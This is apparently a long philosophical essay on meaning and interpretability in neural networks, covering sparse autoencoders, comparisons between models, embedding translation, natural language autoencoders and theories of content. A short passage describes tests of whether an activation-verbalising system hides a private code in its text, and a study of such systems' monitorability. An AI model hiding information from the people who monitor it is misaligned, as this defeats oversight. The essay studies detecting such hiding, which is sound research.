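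However, a more stable design can reconstruct the activations less accurately. At a similar level of sparsity, the older ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer design in the main experiment. Longer training reduced instability, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after training on ten times as many tokens as in the main experiment.

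Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that their features are correct. If all the runs started from the same seed, they would produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe a study that seemed to find matching latents in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They report learning from Google DeepMind that the autoencoders had all started from the same seed. Runs with different seeds could also agree because they share a bias. In the colour example, every autoencoder with room for nine directions might learn the combinations, even if the network always reads colours and shapes separately.

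### More than one true decomposition

Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition, as much of this work assumes. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level of life. A neuron firing can be a single step in one explanation and a complicated process involving ion channels in another. If networks are similar, feature splitting may not be an anomaly. A latent for base64 and the three narrower latents that replace it could describe the same network at two levels of detail, and each might be useful for a different purpose.

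This view, called *explanatory pluralism*, suits the colour example well. Someone who wants to change the colour of things in the model's descriptions needs the colour directions, but to find out why the model makes mistakes only about blue squares, they may need the combination of blue and square. Both descriptions can be true of the network, and asking which one is correct adds nothing to our understanding of it.

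Pluralists can still hold that there are facts about features. A biologist who accepts both organs and cells thinks that both exist, whereas Quine thought that nothing made either of two rival translations correct. Pluralists can also reject some descriptions as wrong. A description based on a direction like w in the singular-plural example misrepresents how the model normally works, whatever level of detail a researcher prefers.

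Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and type of explanation the same, so their results are harder for a pluralist to accommodate. Biologists describe a body in terms of organs or cells to answer different questions, but two circuits proposed as the part of the network responsible for XOR are rival answers to the same question. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If rival circuits also made identical predictions for every intervention, a pluralist could accept both. Until someone has done those interventions, one of the circuits may be mistaken.

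### Dictionaries and translation manuals

Two dictionaries for one network resemble two translation manuals because in both cases one change can cancel another. A reconstruction multiplies directions by coefficients, so a change in the directions can cancel a change in the coefficients, as it did for the two descriptions of (2, 1). Similarly, the manual that translated "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" also translated "is the same as" differently, so the villager's answer remained true.

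In Quine's example of rival translation manuals, both linguists heard the villager say "Gavagai" and differ only about its content. Researchers who describe the same network with dictionaries of six and nine directions also disagree about the vehicles, that is, about which items in the network have content at all.

Quine's linguist also faces a version of this problem, because she has to decide how to divide sentences into words. An activation is like a sentence, which anyone can observe, and a direction is like a word, which someone has to pick out. Quine thought that a way of dividing sentences only had to fit what speakers are disposed to say. A way of dividing activations also has to fit the network's weights, which may or may not process blue separately from square. Whether they do is a question about a mechanism, and Quine never claimed that such questions lack answers.

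He could therefore accept that the network uses exactly six directions and still deny that they have definite contents. The fact that later layers read the blue direction separately doesn't show whether it is about blue things or about the light that reaches the camera from them. The evidence on autoencoders does little to support that denial, because most disagreements between dictionaries come from incomplete searches, biased penalties or tests that nobody has run yet.

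The same evidence is more awkward for a realist who hopes to count a network's inner meanings by counting its directions. Suppose some later units respond to single colours and shapes while others respond to combinations. She could count the six colours and shapes, the nine combinations, or all fifteen as concepts. She might say instead that a network has the concept of a blue square whenever it has "blue" and "square" and can combine them. But then the number of concepts no longer depends on the number of directions, and she needs another way to decide whether there is one concept or two.

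## When two models can be said to share a concept

Researchers also compare networks and say that two of them have the same concept. Two models might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge with completely different lists of numbers. The question of what would make these two states the same in content is the question of synonymy again, asked about activations instead of words. A good answer has to avoid the circularity that Quine found in definitions of synonymy. Activations have an advantage over words here because anyone can measure the distances between them.

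### Position and distance

In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a brain state is its position in a space with one dimension for each neuron. States with similar contents would be nearby points, so the state for orange might lie between those for red and yellow. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that two brains can have different numbers of neurons, and a point in a space of 50 dimensions is neither near to nor far from a point in a space of 60. Even if the numbers matched, Churchland would need a way to match the dimensions of one space to those of the other. If he matched them by what they represent, he would be assuming the sameness of content he was trying to explain.

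Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) that nobody needs to compare positions. A researcher can give both networks the same inputs, measure the distances between activations inside each network, and compare the two lists of distances. Suppose model A has two neurons and model B has three:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
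| dog | (0, 3) | (1, 1, 7) |
| car | (4, 0) | (1, 9, 1) |

The distances from cat to dog, cat to car and dog to car are 3, 4 and 5 in model A, and 6, 8 and 10 in model B. The correlation between the two lists measures how similar the arrangements are:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the distances for the same pair of inputs in each model, and ā and b̄ are the averages. In the example, r = 4/√(2 × 8) = 1, the highest possible value, even though the models have different numbers of dimensions. If model B's distances had been 6, 10 and 8, with the car closer to the dog than to the cat, r would have been 0.5.

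Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colours. They varied how the inputs encoded the colours and how many neurons the middle layer had, and found that the networks still arranged the colours in similar ways internally. This answers the objection that networks with different numbers of dimensions can't be compared. The method also avoids assuming in advance which states share a meaning, because the researcher matches the two networks' states by the inputs that produced them, much as Quine's linguist matches "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" by noticing when people say each.

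Another common measure looks only at each input's closest neighbours. If N_A(x) and N_B(x) are the k inputs nearest to x in the two models, the overlap at x is

|N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

and the researcher averages this over all the inputs. If six of the ten nearest neighbours of "cat" are the same in both models, the overlap there is 0.6.

These measures give degrees of similarity, whereas sharing a concept sounds like a yes-or-no matter. Setting a threshold doesn't fix this because, as with stimulus meanings that nearly coincide, model A can match model B and B can match model C while A and C fall short. So even a good similarity measure doesn't sort the states of many models into separate shared concepts.

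### How much an arrangement can settle

Laakso and Cottrell knew which input produced each activation. Some philosophers and researchers go further and suggest that the arrangement of activations alone might determine what each state represents. Whether this is possible depends partly on how regular the arrangement is.

A model might place four concepts at the corners of a square, in the order hot, wet, cold, dry, with sides of length 1 and diagonals of length 1.41. Someone who sees the points without labels, and knows only how far apart the concepts should be, has to put the labels back. She can put "hot" at any of the four corners. "Cold" must then go at the opposite corner, and "wet" can go at either of the remaining two, which leaves one place for "dry". Of the 24 possible labellings, 4 × 2 = 8 therefore fit all the distances perfectly, but only one is correct.

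Now suppose the four points are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 3). The six distances between them are 1, 2, 2.24, 4.12, 4.24 and 5. Since no two are equal, each pair of points can only be matched with itself. The distances therefore allow only one labelling, whereas those of a square allow several.

The irregular distances between the four points fix which label belongs to which point, but only for an interpreter who already knows that the labels are "hot", "wet", "cold" and "dry". Four towns could have the same six distances between them in kilometres, and the points would fit the towns just as well. The interpreter could therefore exchange the whole set of contents for another, as Quine's proxy functions do when they replace the objects and adjust the relations to match.

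Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested the bolder idea on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the similarities between their incoming weights. The similarities form a table G, in which G[i, j] is the cosine between the weights of neurons i and j. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose order was known, and then looked for the reordering σ of a new network's neurons that made this sum smallest:

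Σᵢⱼ (G_reference[i, j] − G_new[σ(i), σ(j)])²

The search covered all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten neurons. For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, it identified every digit correctly. For networks trained without dropout, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, even though the two kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. When Lässig used only two output neurons from each dropout network, the search did no better than chance, because two points have only one distance between them, and it stays the same when they change places.

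This is a striking result about how alike trained networks are. Lässig draws a stronger conclusion, that relational structure can determine what a neuron represents without an external convention. That is hard to accept because the reference table came from five networks whose neurons somebody had already labelled. The search matched new neurons to old ones and copied the labels across. If the person labelling the reference networks had given the sevens a different label, the search would have copied that label just as successfully.

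Lässig anticipates the objection that the method is itself an outside decoder, and replies that it discovers structure in the networks rather than imposing it. That is true, but the list of ten digits still came from outside, and Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures ambiguity given a context that includes the dataset and the property to be decoded. Lässig hopes that a universal decoder might one day need no context. A decoder could identify which of two datasets a dropout network had learned with 99.8% accuracy, but it too had learned from networks with known datasets.

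The difference between ordinary and dropout training raises another doubt about whether structure determines content. In the ordinary networks, many wrong orders fit the arrangement almost as well as the right one. If structure determined content, neurons in these networks would have much less definite contents than those in the dropout networks. Yet a neuron that reliably responds to sevens seems to be about sevens to the same degree in both.

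A philosophical version of the bolder idea is *conceptual role theory*, on which a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give the example of postage stamps, which could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, but would all still be connected with payment, letters and delivery. Language models learn many such connections from text, so the paper argues that they probably have some of what gives human concepts their meaning. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, and add that a person can use the right relations to work out what a word refers to.

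Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, imagines two communities, perhaps of humans and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they have no concepts in common. By coincidence, they have the same number of concepts, use the same words, and string those words together with the same probabilities. A model trained on the humans' texts would be the same as one trained on the ants' texts, and no one could tell from the model which community's concepts its words express. Nissani concludes that language models can't understand what they write.

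The coincidence is extremely improbable, but it only needs to be possible to show that statistical relations among words don't determine reference. The conclusion about understanding needs further argument, because a model trained on human texts has a causal history that leads back to human affairs and not to those of ants. On an account like Shea's, that history helps determine what the model's states are about. Nissani's argument counts against the view that relations inside a model are enough on their own, but it doesn't rule out that they could be enough when combined with something else.

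### Convergence between large models

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, an ambitious interpretation of the similarities between models. According to Landau and Keren, Huh and colleagues found that models arrange the same inputs more similarly as they become larger and more capable, even when one model handles text and the other handles images. They suggested that the models are all approaching a single representation of the reality behind their data, as Plato thought that the many things people see reflect a single world of Forms.

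A later test weakened the evidence. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved mathematically that larger models have more chances to look similar by accident, so similarity scores can rise with size even if the models have nothing more in common. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. Some local similarities survived, so models may place the same things close together even if their overall layouts differ. Gröger and colleagues called this an Aristotelian view.

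Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment wouldn't show what the aligned states represent, because it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. Alignment is evidence that two models agree, but they would get the same score whether both mistake badly lit horses for dogs or both have a state that represents dogs and badly lit horses alike.

Landau and Keren point out that models trained on large datasets might develop similar structures because these are useful, which is a much weaker claim than that the models are converging on reality itself. Two models trained to predict human writing already share a task and a type of data, which could explain similarities between them without the Platonic representation hypothesis.

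### Translation without a dictionary

A measure of similarity needs inputs that both models have processed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one model's text embeddings into another's without shared inputs. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that a model produces for whole passages, and search engines use them to find passages on similar subjects. They trained the translator on a set of embeddings from each model, made from different texts, with no embedding in one set matched to one in the other.

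The translator, which they called vec2vec, had several goals in training. Another network tried to tell its translations from real embeddings, and the translator learned to fool it. Relations between translated passages had to resemble those in the target space. And translating an embedding x into the other space and back again had to return something close to x:

cycle loss = average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖²

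Cycle consistency, the requirement that translating a concept into the other model and back returns the original, is weak by itself. Suppose hot, wet, cold and dry sit in that order around the corners of a square in both models. If F₁ moves every concept one corner round, so that hot becomes wet and wet becomes cold, and F₂ moves everything back, the cycle loss is zero and all the distances are right, but every translation is wrong. If the four concepts are equally common, a discriminator trained to tell translated representations from real ones can't detect the error either. A translator can find the correct pairing only if the real arrangement is irregular in the same way in both models.

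Results from Jha and colleagues suggest that one model's embedding of a passage can often be translated into another's. They tested 20 pairings of five embedding models on passages like those used in training. They compared each translation with 8,192 candidates, one of which was the other model's embedding of the same passage. Depending on the pairing, the correct candidate was closest 82% to 100% of the time, and the average cosine similarity between translation and target ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

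Six of the twenty pairings were easy tests of the translator. They involve three models built on BERT, whose untranslated embeddings already matched their counterparts at least 99% of the time. Churchland's original proposal, to compare positions directly, seems to work for closely related models, probably because they inherited the same axes. In the other fourteen pairings, untranslated embeddings almost never matched their counterparts, so matching them depended on the translator.

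The translation method was less reliable on unfamiliar material. On hospital records, one translator ranked the correct candidate first only 1% of the time, although its average cosine similarity was still 0.82. A translation can evidently be close to the correct candidate but closer to others. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

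*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) reports matching or better results with a much simpler method. It groups each model's embeddings into clusters and measures the similarities between clusters within each model. It then looks for the pairing of clusters across the two models that makes these similarities agree, as Lässig did with digit neurons. The matching often takes a few attempts, so the method repeats it and combines the results. It uses this rough pairing to compute a map close to a rotation, then refines the map. Dar used about 60,000 embeddings, compared with two million for the original method.

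The two designs bear differently on the object claim. Jha and colleagues map embeddings from both models into a shared middle space, where two embeddings of the same text end up almost identical, and they describe this space as a "universal language". Dar's method maps one model's space directly to the other's. If a rotation is enough to translate between the models, the middle space is a convenience for the translator, and successful translation through it gives no reason to think that both embeddings express some third thing, such as a meaning that each model labels in its own way, as in Quine's museum.

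Piantadosi and Hill mention an earlier experiment of this kind with human languages. Lample and colleagues aligned the word representations that models had learned from texts in different languages, and could then translate between the languages without knowing beforehand which words corresponded. Quine's linguist could point at rabbits, while the computer had only text. That it still got so far suggests that the pattern of a language's use contains more information about translation than Quine's discussion of a few villagers' remarks would lead one to expect. But speakers of these languages live in the same world and mostly talk about the same things, so the experiment doesn't rule out coincidences like Nissani's.

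### Turning activations into English

Besides translating one model's states into another's, researchers have tried translating them into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to do this. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation h in the place where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

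FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that output h̄ for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The systems for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training goal doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early experiments, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the score went up. The English is readable because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for it. They began by training both models on summaries in which another Claude model described what a language model might be "thinking about" at a certain point in a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from the style of those summaries.

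They then checked whether the paragraphs contained a private code by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly. The reconstructor responds to the French and English versions in almost the same way, so for it they are nearly synonymous in something like Quine's behavioural sense. This is good evidence that much of the score depends on the ordinary meanings of the words, not on some hidden pattern in their spelling.

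Changing the verbaliser's text can also change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the text suggested it was planning to use "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a text about even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often.

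Many of the verbaliser's statements are nevertheless false. For a passage about Korean historical records, it might identify the subject correctly but name a book the passage doesn't mention. Its broad claims about subject matter were right more often than its claims about details. Removing a true claim from the text damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the trend was noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

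### What a good round trip proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it explains it correctly. In their example, a text says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the score.

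Researchers can test such claims by replacing one feature with another and checking whether the model's output changes as predicted. The reconstruction score involves no such prediction. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found a feature that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had served some other function, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer.

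Šekrst and Geld's argument seems right, and the experiments with "mouse" and "penalty" don't undermine it. In those experiments, researchers changed the model and watched what it did, so the support for the texts comes from the intervention, not the round trip. Even then, Šekrst and Geld point out, the model may be reacting to the edited activation as it would to a new instruction, which doesn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards. They recommend separating claims that identify a state from claims about what it does, and treating claims about what it does as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

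Results from another system support the distinction. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than his system did.

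The most direct test of the argument is an experiment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two systems built for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began its training with ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other with summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement about the text false. After training, the first system had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. However, another Claude model judged 99.3% of the second system's claims to be implausible, meaning untrue of the text.

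The two systems look like rival translation manuals that do equally well by the only standard used in training, though one is nearly all false. However, their rivalry is less deep than that between Quine's manuals. Only 7.6% of the *first* system's claims were plausible by the end, so neither system was much good. The two also had something important in common, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it was inventing falsehoods. A third system, trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary descriptions, which deals with the last word, reached 0.67. Most of the reconstruction may therefore depend on a small true part that both systems share.

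Anyone who reads the original passage can see that one manual describes a recipe as a text about dogs. Quine's rival translation manuals were supposed to fit all the evidence, whereas these fit only the reconstruction score. The experiment is a clear case of underdetermination by one test, and further tests can settle much of it. Training also limits what the descriptions can contain. When Claude added a sentence to every description saying that Carthage must be destroyed, training removed it completely within 100 steps, because a sentence that is the same in every description doesn't help reconstruct the passage.

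### Shared meanings or a workable manual

According to realists about inner meanings, translation between models works because both models have the same concepts, such as the concept of a dog, and the translator pairs the states that carry them. Failures such as the one on hospital records don't refute this view, because that translator was trained on general questions and answers, and the failure may come from its training rather than from the models.

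The explanation adds little, though. The models learned from writing by people who use words in similar ways about the same world, which is a good reason to expect similar arrangements. Similarities between related models are even easier to explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a system trained to describe one model's activations works almost as well on versions of the model given a little further training. Those versions still have nearly the same weights, which explains the result without a shared concept. To support her view, the realist would need a case in which two models' shared concepts predicted something that their training, weights and activations did not.

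The pairing of states between two models is not arbitrary. A translator that maps passages about dogs to passages about tax law fails a test that others pass. Because the states are arranged irregularly, very few pairings preserve the distances between them, and the experiments without paired examples show that a computer can often find a good one. Quine expected many translation manuals to fit equally well, which looks too pessimistic when the question is which state in one model corresponds to which in another.

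Quine's point about reference still holds, since someone can reinterpret both models together. If a proxy function reassigns the contents of model A's states, the same function can reassign those of the matching states in model B, and the states will match as well as before. So there can be a fact about whether two models' states correspond without a further fact about what those states represent. Quine was willing to say that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are alike in meaning without accepting that there is a meaning they share, and the evidence on translation supports the same view of activations.

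On this reading, "models A and B share a concept of dogs" means roughly that some state of A corresponds to some state of B under a map that works well for both models, and that people interpret both states as being about dogs. This paraphrase refers to states and maps, without treating the concept as a separate object. Sharing is then a matter of degree, and two models may share a concept over one range of texts but not another. Establishing that they do requires evidence about how each model uses the state as well as about geometry, since two states can occupy matching positions and still affect later layers differently.

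## Attributing content without inner meanings

When people say that two models share a concept of dogs, they are partly interpreting a state of each model as being about dogs. Such interpretations can be wrong. Several philosophers have tried to explain what makes "the model represents that p" true without appealing to an inner meaning, though one might suspect that only an inner meaning could make an interpretation right. They appeal to physical states, behaviour, surroundings and history, and some add the purposes of whoever is describing the system.

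### Working out what Karl believes

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing else about him. She knows how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing and what has happened to him. From these facts she has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean.

Lewis isn't proposing a practical method. He wants to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another. His answer is that attributions are correct if they fit the physical facts and some principles that people already rely on to make sense of one another:

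- Charity: Karl believes and wants what the interpreter thinks he ought to, given his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to say only what is true in their language, and expect this of each other.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the conditions under which each of his sentences is true.
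- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
- Triangle: his beliefs are the same whether one states them in his language or the interpreter's.

Suppose Karl raises his arm as a bus approaches. He may want a ride and believe that a raised arm stops buses. His action would make just as much sense if he wanted the road to himself and believed that raised arms frighten buses away. Rationalization allows both interpretations, but Charity excludes the second, because nothing in Karl's past gave him a reason to believe that raised arms frighten buses.

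Davidson had named the project in a 1973 article, but he gave his interpreter less evidence. She starts from the sentences Karl holds true. Davidson explains in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that she has to work out Karl's beliefs and meanings together, because she can't know either in detail before she knows the other. If Karl keeps saying the same short sentence in bright sunshine, she could translate it as "It's raining" and conclude that he is always wrong about the weather, but the principle of charity gives her reason to prefer "It's sunny". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while Lewis's may also use what goes on inside the subject. Only Lewis's interpreter could therefore use a neural network's activations as evidence.

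Neither version puts a meaning inside Karl. Lewis describes Karl as related to propositions, which he thinks are at least harmless. He reads Quine's attack on the museum myth as an objection to assuming that our relations to propositions are definite and need no explanation, not to believing in propositions. In Lewis's account, the proposition is part of the description of Karl, and everything that makes the description true is physical.

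Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. He grants Quine that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what their parts mean. He also expects cases in which no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises do equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs. If somebody proved they could, he says, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. He presents this as a matter of faith, which gives a sceptic no reason to agree. Quine also gave too few examples of rival translations for whole sentences to compel agreement.

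### Patterns that anyone could find

Lewis's principles determine which interpretation is best, but a sceptic could still ask whether there is anything in the world for it to describe. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test. Take a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, each alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits, but stating the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots break the rule, the description must also list them, at about ten bits each, but this still saves many bits. If a random quarter of the dots break it, an efficient code needs about 730 bits. If a random half do, the rule saves nothing. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

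He applies this to belief using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. One could in principle build a computer out of these cells, and Dennett imagines one that plays chess. An observer who applied the rule to each cell would have to follow a few trillion cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict the next move. If she assumed that the configuration wanted to win, she could usually make a good guess by looking for the best move. Dennett holds that this saving in effort makes it true that the configuration wants to win.

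Fodor thought such a pattern could be real only if it matched sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett disagrees because he thinks knowledge can be tacit. On his account, internal states produce the behaviour, but there needn't be a separate state for each belief.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, which measures how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. An interpretation is good if a short program could carry it out. This test would help rule out the flexible maps that made untrained networks appear to run algorithms, because a map that performs most of the computation itself is unlikely to be short.

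### Numbers for water and sentences for beliefs

Davidson had a different comparison. Water at 20°C is also at 68°F, and nobody thinks that the two numbers contradict each other or that either number is in the water. They are ways of indicating where the water's state lies in relation to other states. The conversion is F = 1.8C + 32:

| | Cool water | Warm water | Hot water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 40 |
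| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 104 |

The cool, warm and hot water are in the same order on both scales. Comparisons between differences are also the same, because the step from warm to hot is twice the step from cool to warm in both Celsius (20 and 10 degrees) and Fahrenheit (36 and 18). Ratios differ, though. The hot water's temperature is twice the warm water's in Celsius (40 and 20) but only about 1.5 times in Fahrenheit (104 and 68), so "the hot water is twice as hot as the warm water" describes a feature of the Celsius scale, not of the water.

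On the measurement-theoretic account, "Karl believes that Paris is in France" relates Karl to a proposition in the way that "the water is at 20°C" relates water to a number. The proposition picks out one of Karl's states by its place among his other possible states. It has no effect on him, and he needn't contain anything with the proposition's structure. *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) traces this idea to several philosophers of the late 1970s and early 1980s, including Davidson, Dennett and Churchland, and Matthews (2007) develops it at length in *The measure of mind*.

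We can convert a Celsius temperature C to any scale of the form aC + b, as long as a is positive. Whatever stays the same under all such changes is a fact about the water. To work as well for the mind, the view needs a similar account of which changes we can make to the propositions we attribute.

When we use numbers to describe the strength of someone's desires, we can tell which features of the numbers reflect facts about the person. Suppose Karl's desires for tea, coffee and no drink are 6, 10 and 0. He will choose tea over a coin toss between coffee and nothing, because the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If we double every number and add 10, tea is worth 22 and the toss 20, so we predict the same choice. Lewis therefore treats the zero and the unit of desire as arbitrary. How much Karl prefers tea to nothing, compared with how much he prefers coffee to tea, is a fact about him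 because it is the same on both scales, whereas the claim that he wants coffee 1.67 times as much as tea holds only on the first.

It is harder to say which changes are permitted when we describe the contents of beliefs. If we may only replace a sentence with a synonym, the view depends on synonymy, which Quine said nobody had explained. If we may make any change that preserves truth values and the links between beliefs, we may use proxy functions, and "Karl's belief is about rabbits" then depends on our scheme of description, as "twice as hot" does. Lewis's concession to Quine suggests a middle course, on which we may reinterpret the parts of sentences but must not change the truth conditions of whole sentences.

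Choosing between these requires a list of the relations that any good description of beliefs must preserve. Physicists can list such relations for temperature, such as which of two bodies warms the other when they touch, without mentioning numbers. For beliefs, the list might include what evidence produces a state, which other states it leads to and what actions it helps to cause. These seem like the right relations to consider, but until someone specifies the list, the comparison with temperature only describes what a solution would look like.

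Dennett thinks that comparing rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales makes indeterminacy look too harmless, because the two scales never disagree about whether a pond will freeze. He imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella slightly differently and sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and neither can find a pattern in the errors that would improve the theory. Dennett holds that there is then no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. Someone who examined her nerves more closely might have predicted her order, but only by replacing both interpretations with a description in other terms. Interpretability researchers can examine a network this closely far more easily than anyone can examine Ella, so they have less reason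 to settle for two rival interpretations, though what they find might not favour either one.

### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan (2026) removes content from the scientific theory. Her simplest example is a device that adds. A theorist pairs the device's physical states with numbers so that the states for two numbers always lead to the state for their sum. We can then say the states represent those numbers, but this just follows from describing the device as an adder. She sees little point in asking what the states really represent.

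The same movement of a slide rule can be described as addition or multiplication. If we measure the lengths it combines in centimetres, it adds 3.01 to 4.77 to give 7.78. If we treat each length as ten times the base-10 logarithm of a number, it multiplies 2 by 3 to give 6. Both descriptions correctly predict where the slide ends up.

Egan adds facts about the system's normal environment for states that seem to be about the outside world. A state that detects edges, for example, usually occurs when an edge is in view, which explains why the computation helps the animal to see. The theory is then complete, and it doesn't include the claim that anything represents an edge. That claim is a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory to the ability it explains and lets us call some of the system's responses mistakes. For the frog that snaps at flies, Egan would let a theorist choose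 "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

A reader of her summary objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. She replied that theorists do start from abilities described in terms of content, but their explanations needn't use those terms. That seems right, since someone can explain why the sun rises by describing the Earth's rotation, without saying that the sun goes up.

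Egan is a realist about vehicles, which makes her view attractive for networks, where the vehicles are numbers that anyone can inspect. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies object to combining real vehicles with content that, as they see it, describes nothing real. Egan answers in her *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a theorist's interests only supplement the objective facts that help to determine content. In Othello-GPT, for example, the facts about the network would rule out "black" as a gloss on the direction for "mine". Her account would let the theorist choose whether to interpret that direction as representing a disc on a board or a property of the list of moves.

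### Content from outside the machine

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank offers to show her a diagram of the network's ten layers of 128 neurons each, which doesn't help. It then explains that programmers trained the network on old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. With other training data, the same program might have learned to assess people's political affiliation.

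Cappelen and Dever are *externalists*, meaning that they think content depends on a system's relations to its surroundings. They draw partly on the American philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. A student who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that goes back to Aristotle. SmartCredit's history connects its scores to what assessors meant by "high risk", and Cappelen and Dever propose that this history allows it to express that content. They argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to human beings, and try to restate them so that they also apply to machines.

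On this view, the meaning of Lucie's score doesn't depend on what anyone finds it useful to say about it. The internal states matter because they have the history, and they needn't resemble what they represent. The linguistic community matters because training data alone leave several contents open. If the old assessors marked down certain neighbourhoods unfairly, the scores fit both "high risk" and "would have got a low score from these assessors". The assessors' own words already meant "high risk", so an account that includes those words lets us describe the network as having copied their mistakes.

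Cappelen and Dever do give interpreters a role in choosing a theory of content for machines. They suggest a principle of "interpreter-centric knowledge-maximization", roughly that we should prefer the theory on which people learn the most from a system's outputs. They are still realists about what a given output means, but human interests help determine what counts as meaning in a machine.

### A log of a model's thoughts

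Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to pursue Lewis's project using computational facts instead of physical ones. He argues that lists of active concepts aren't enough, because a model with the concepts *kill* and *humans* active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether the model believes a proposition, has it as a goal or is only supposing it. His long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of such states. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win.

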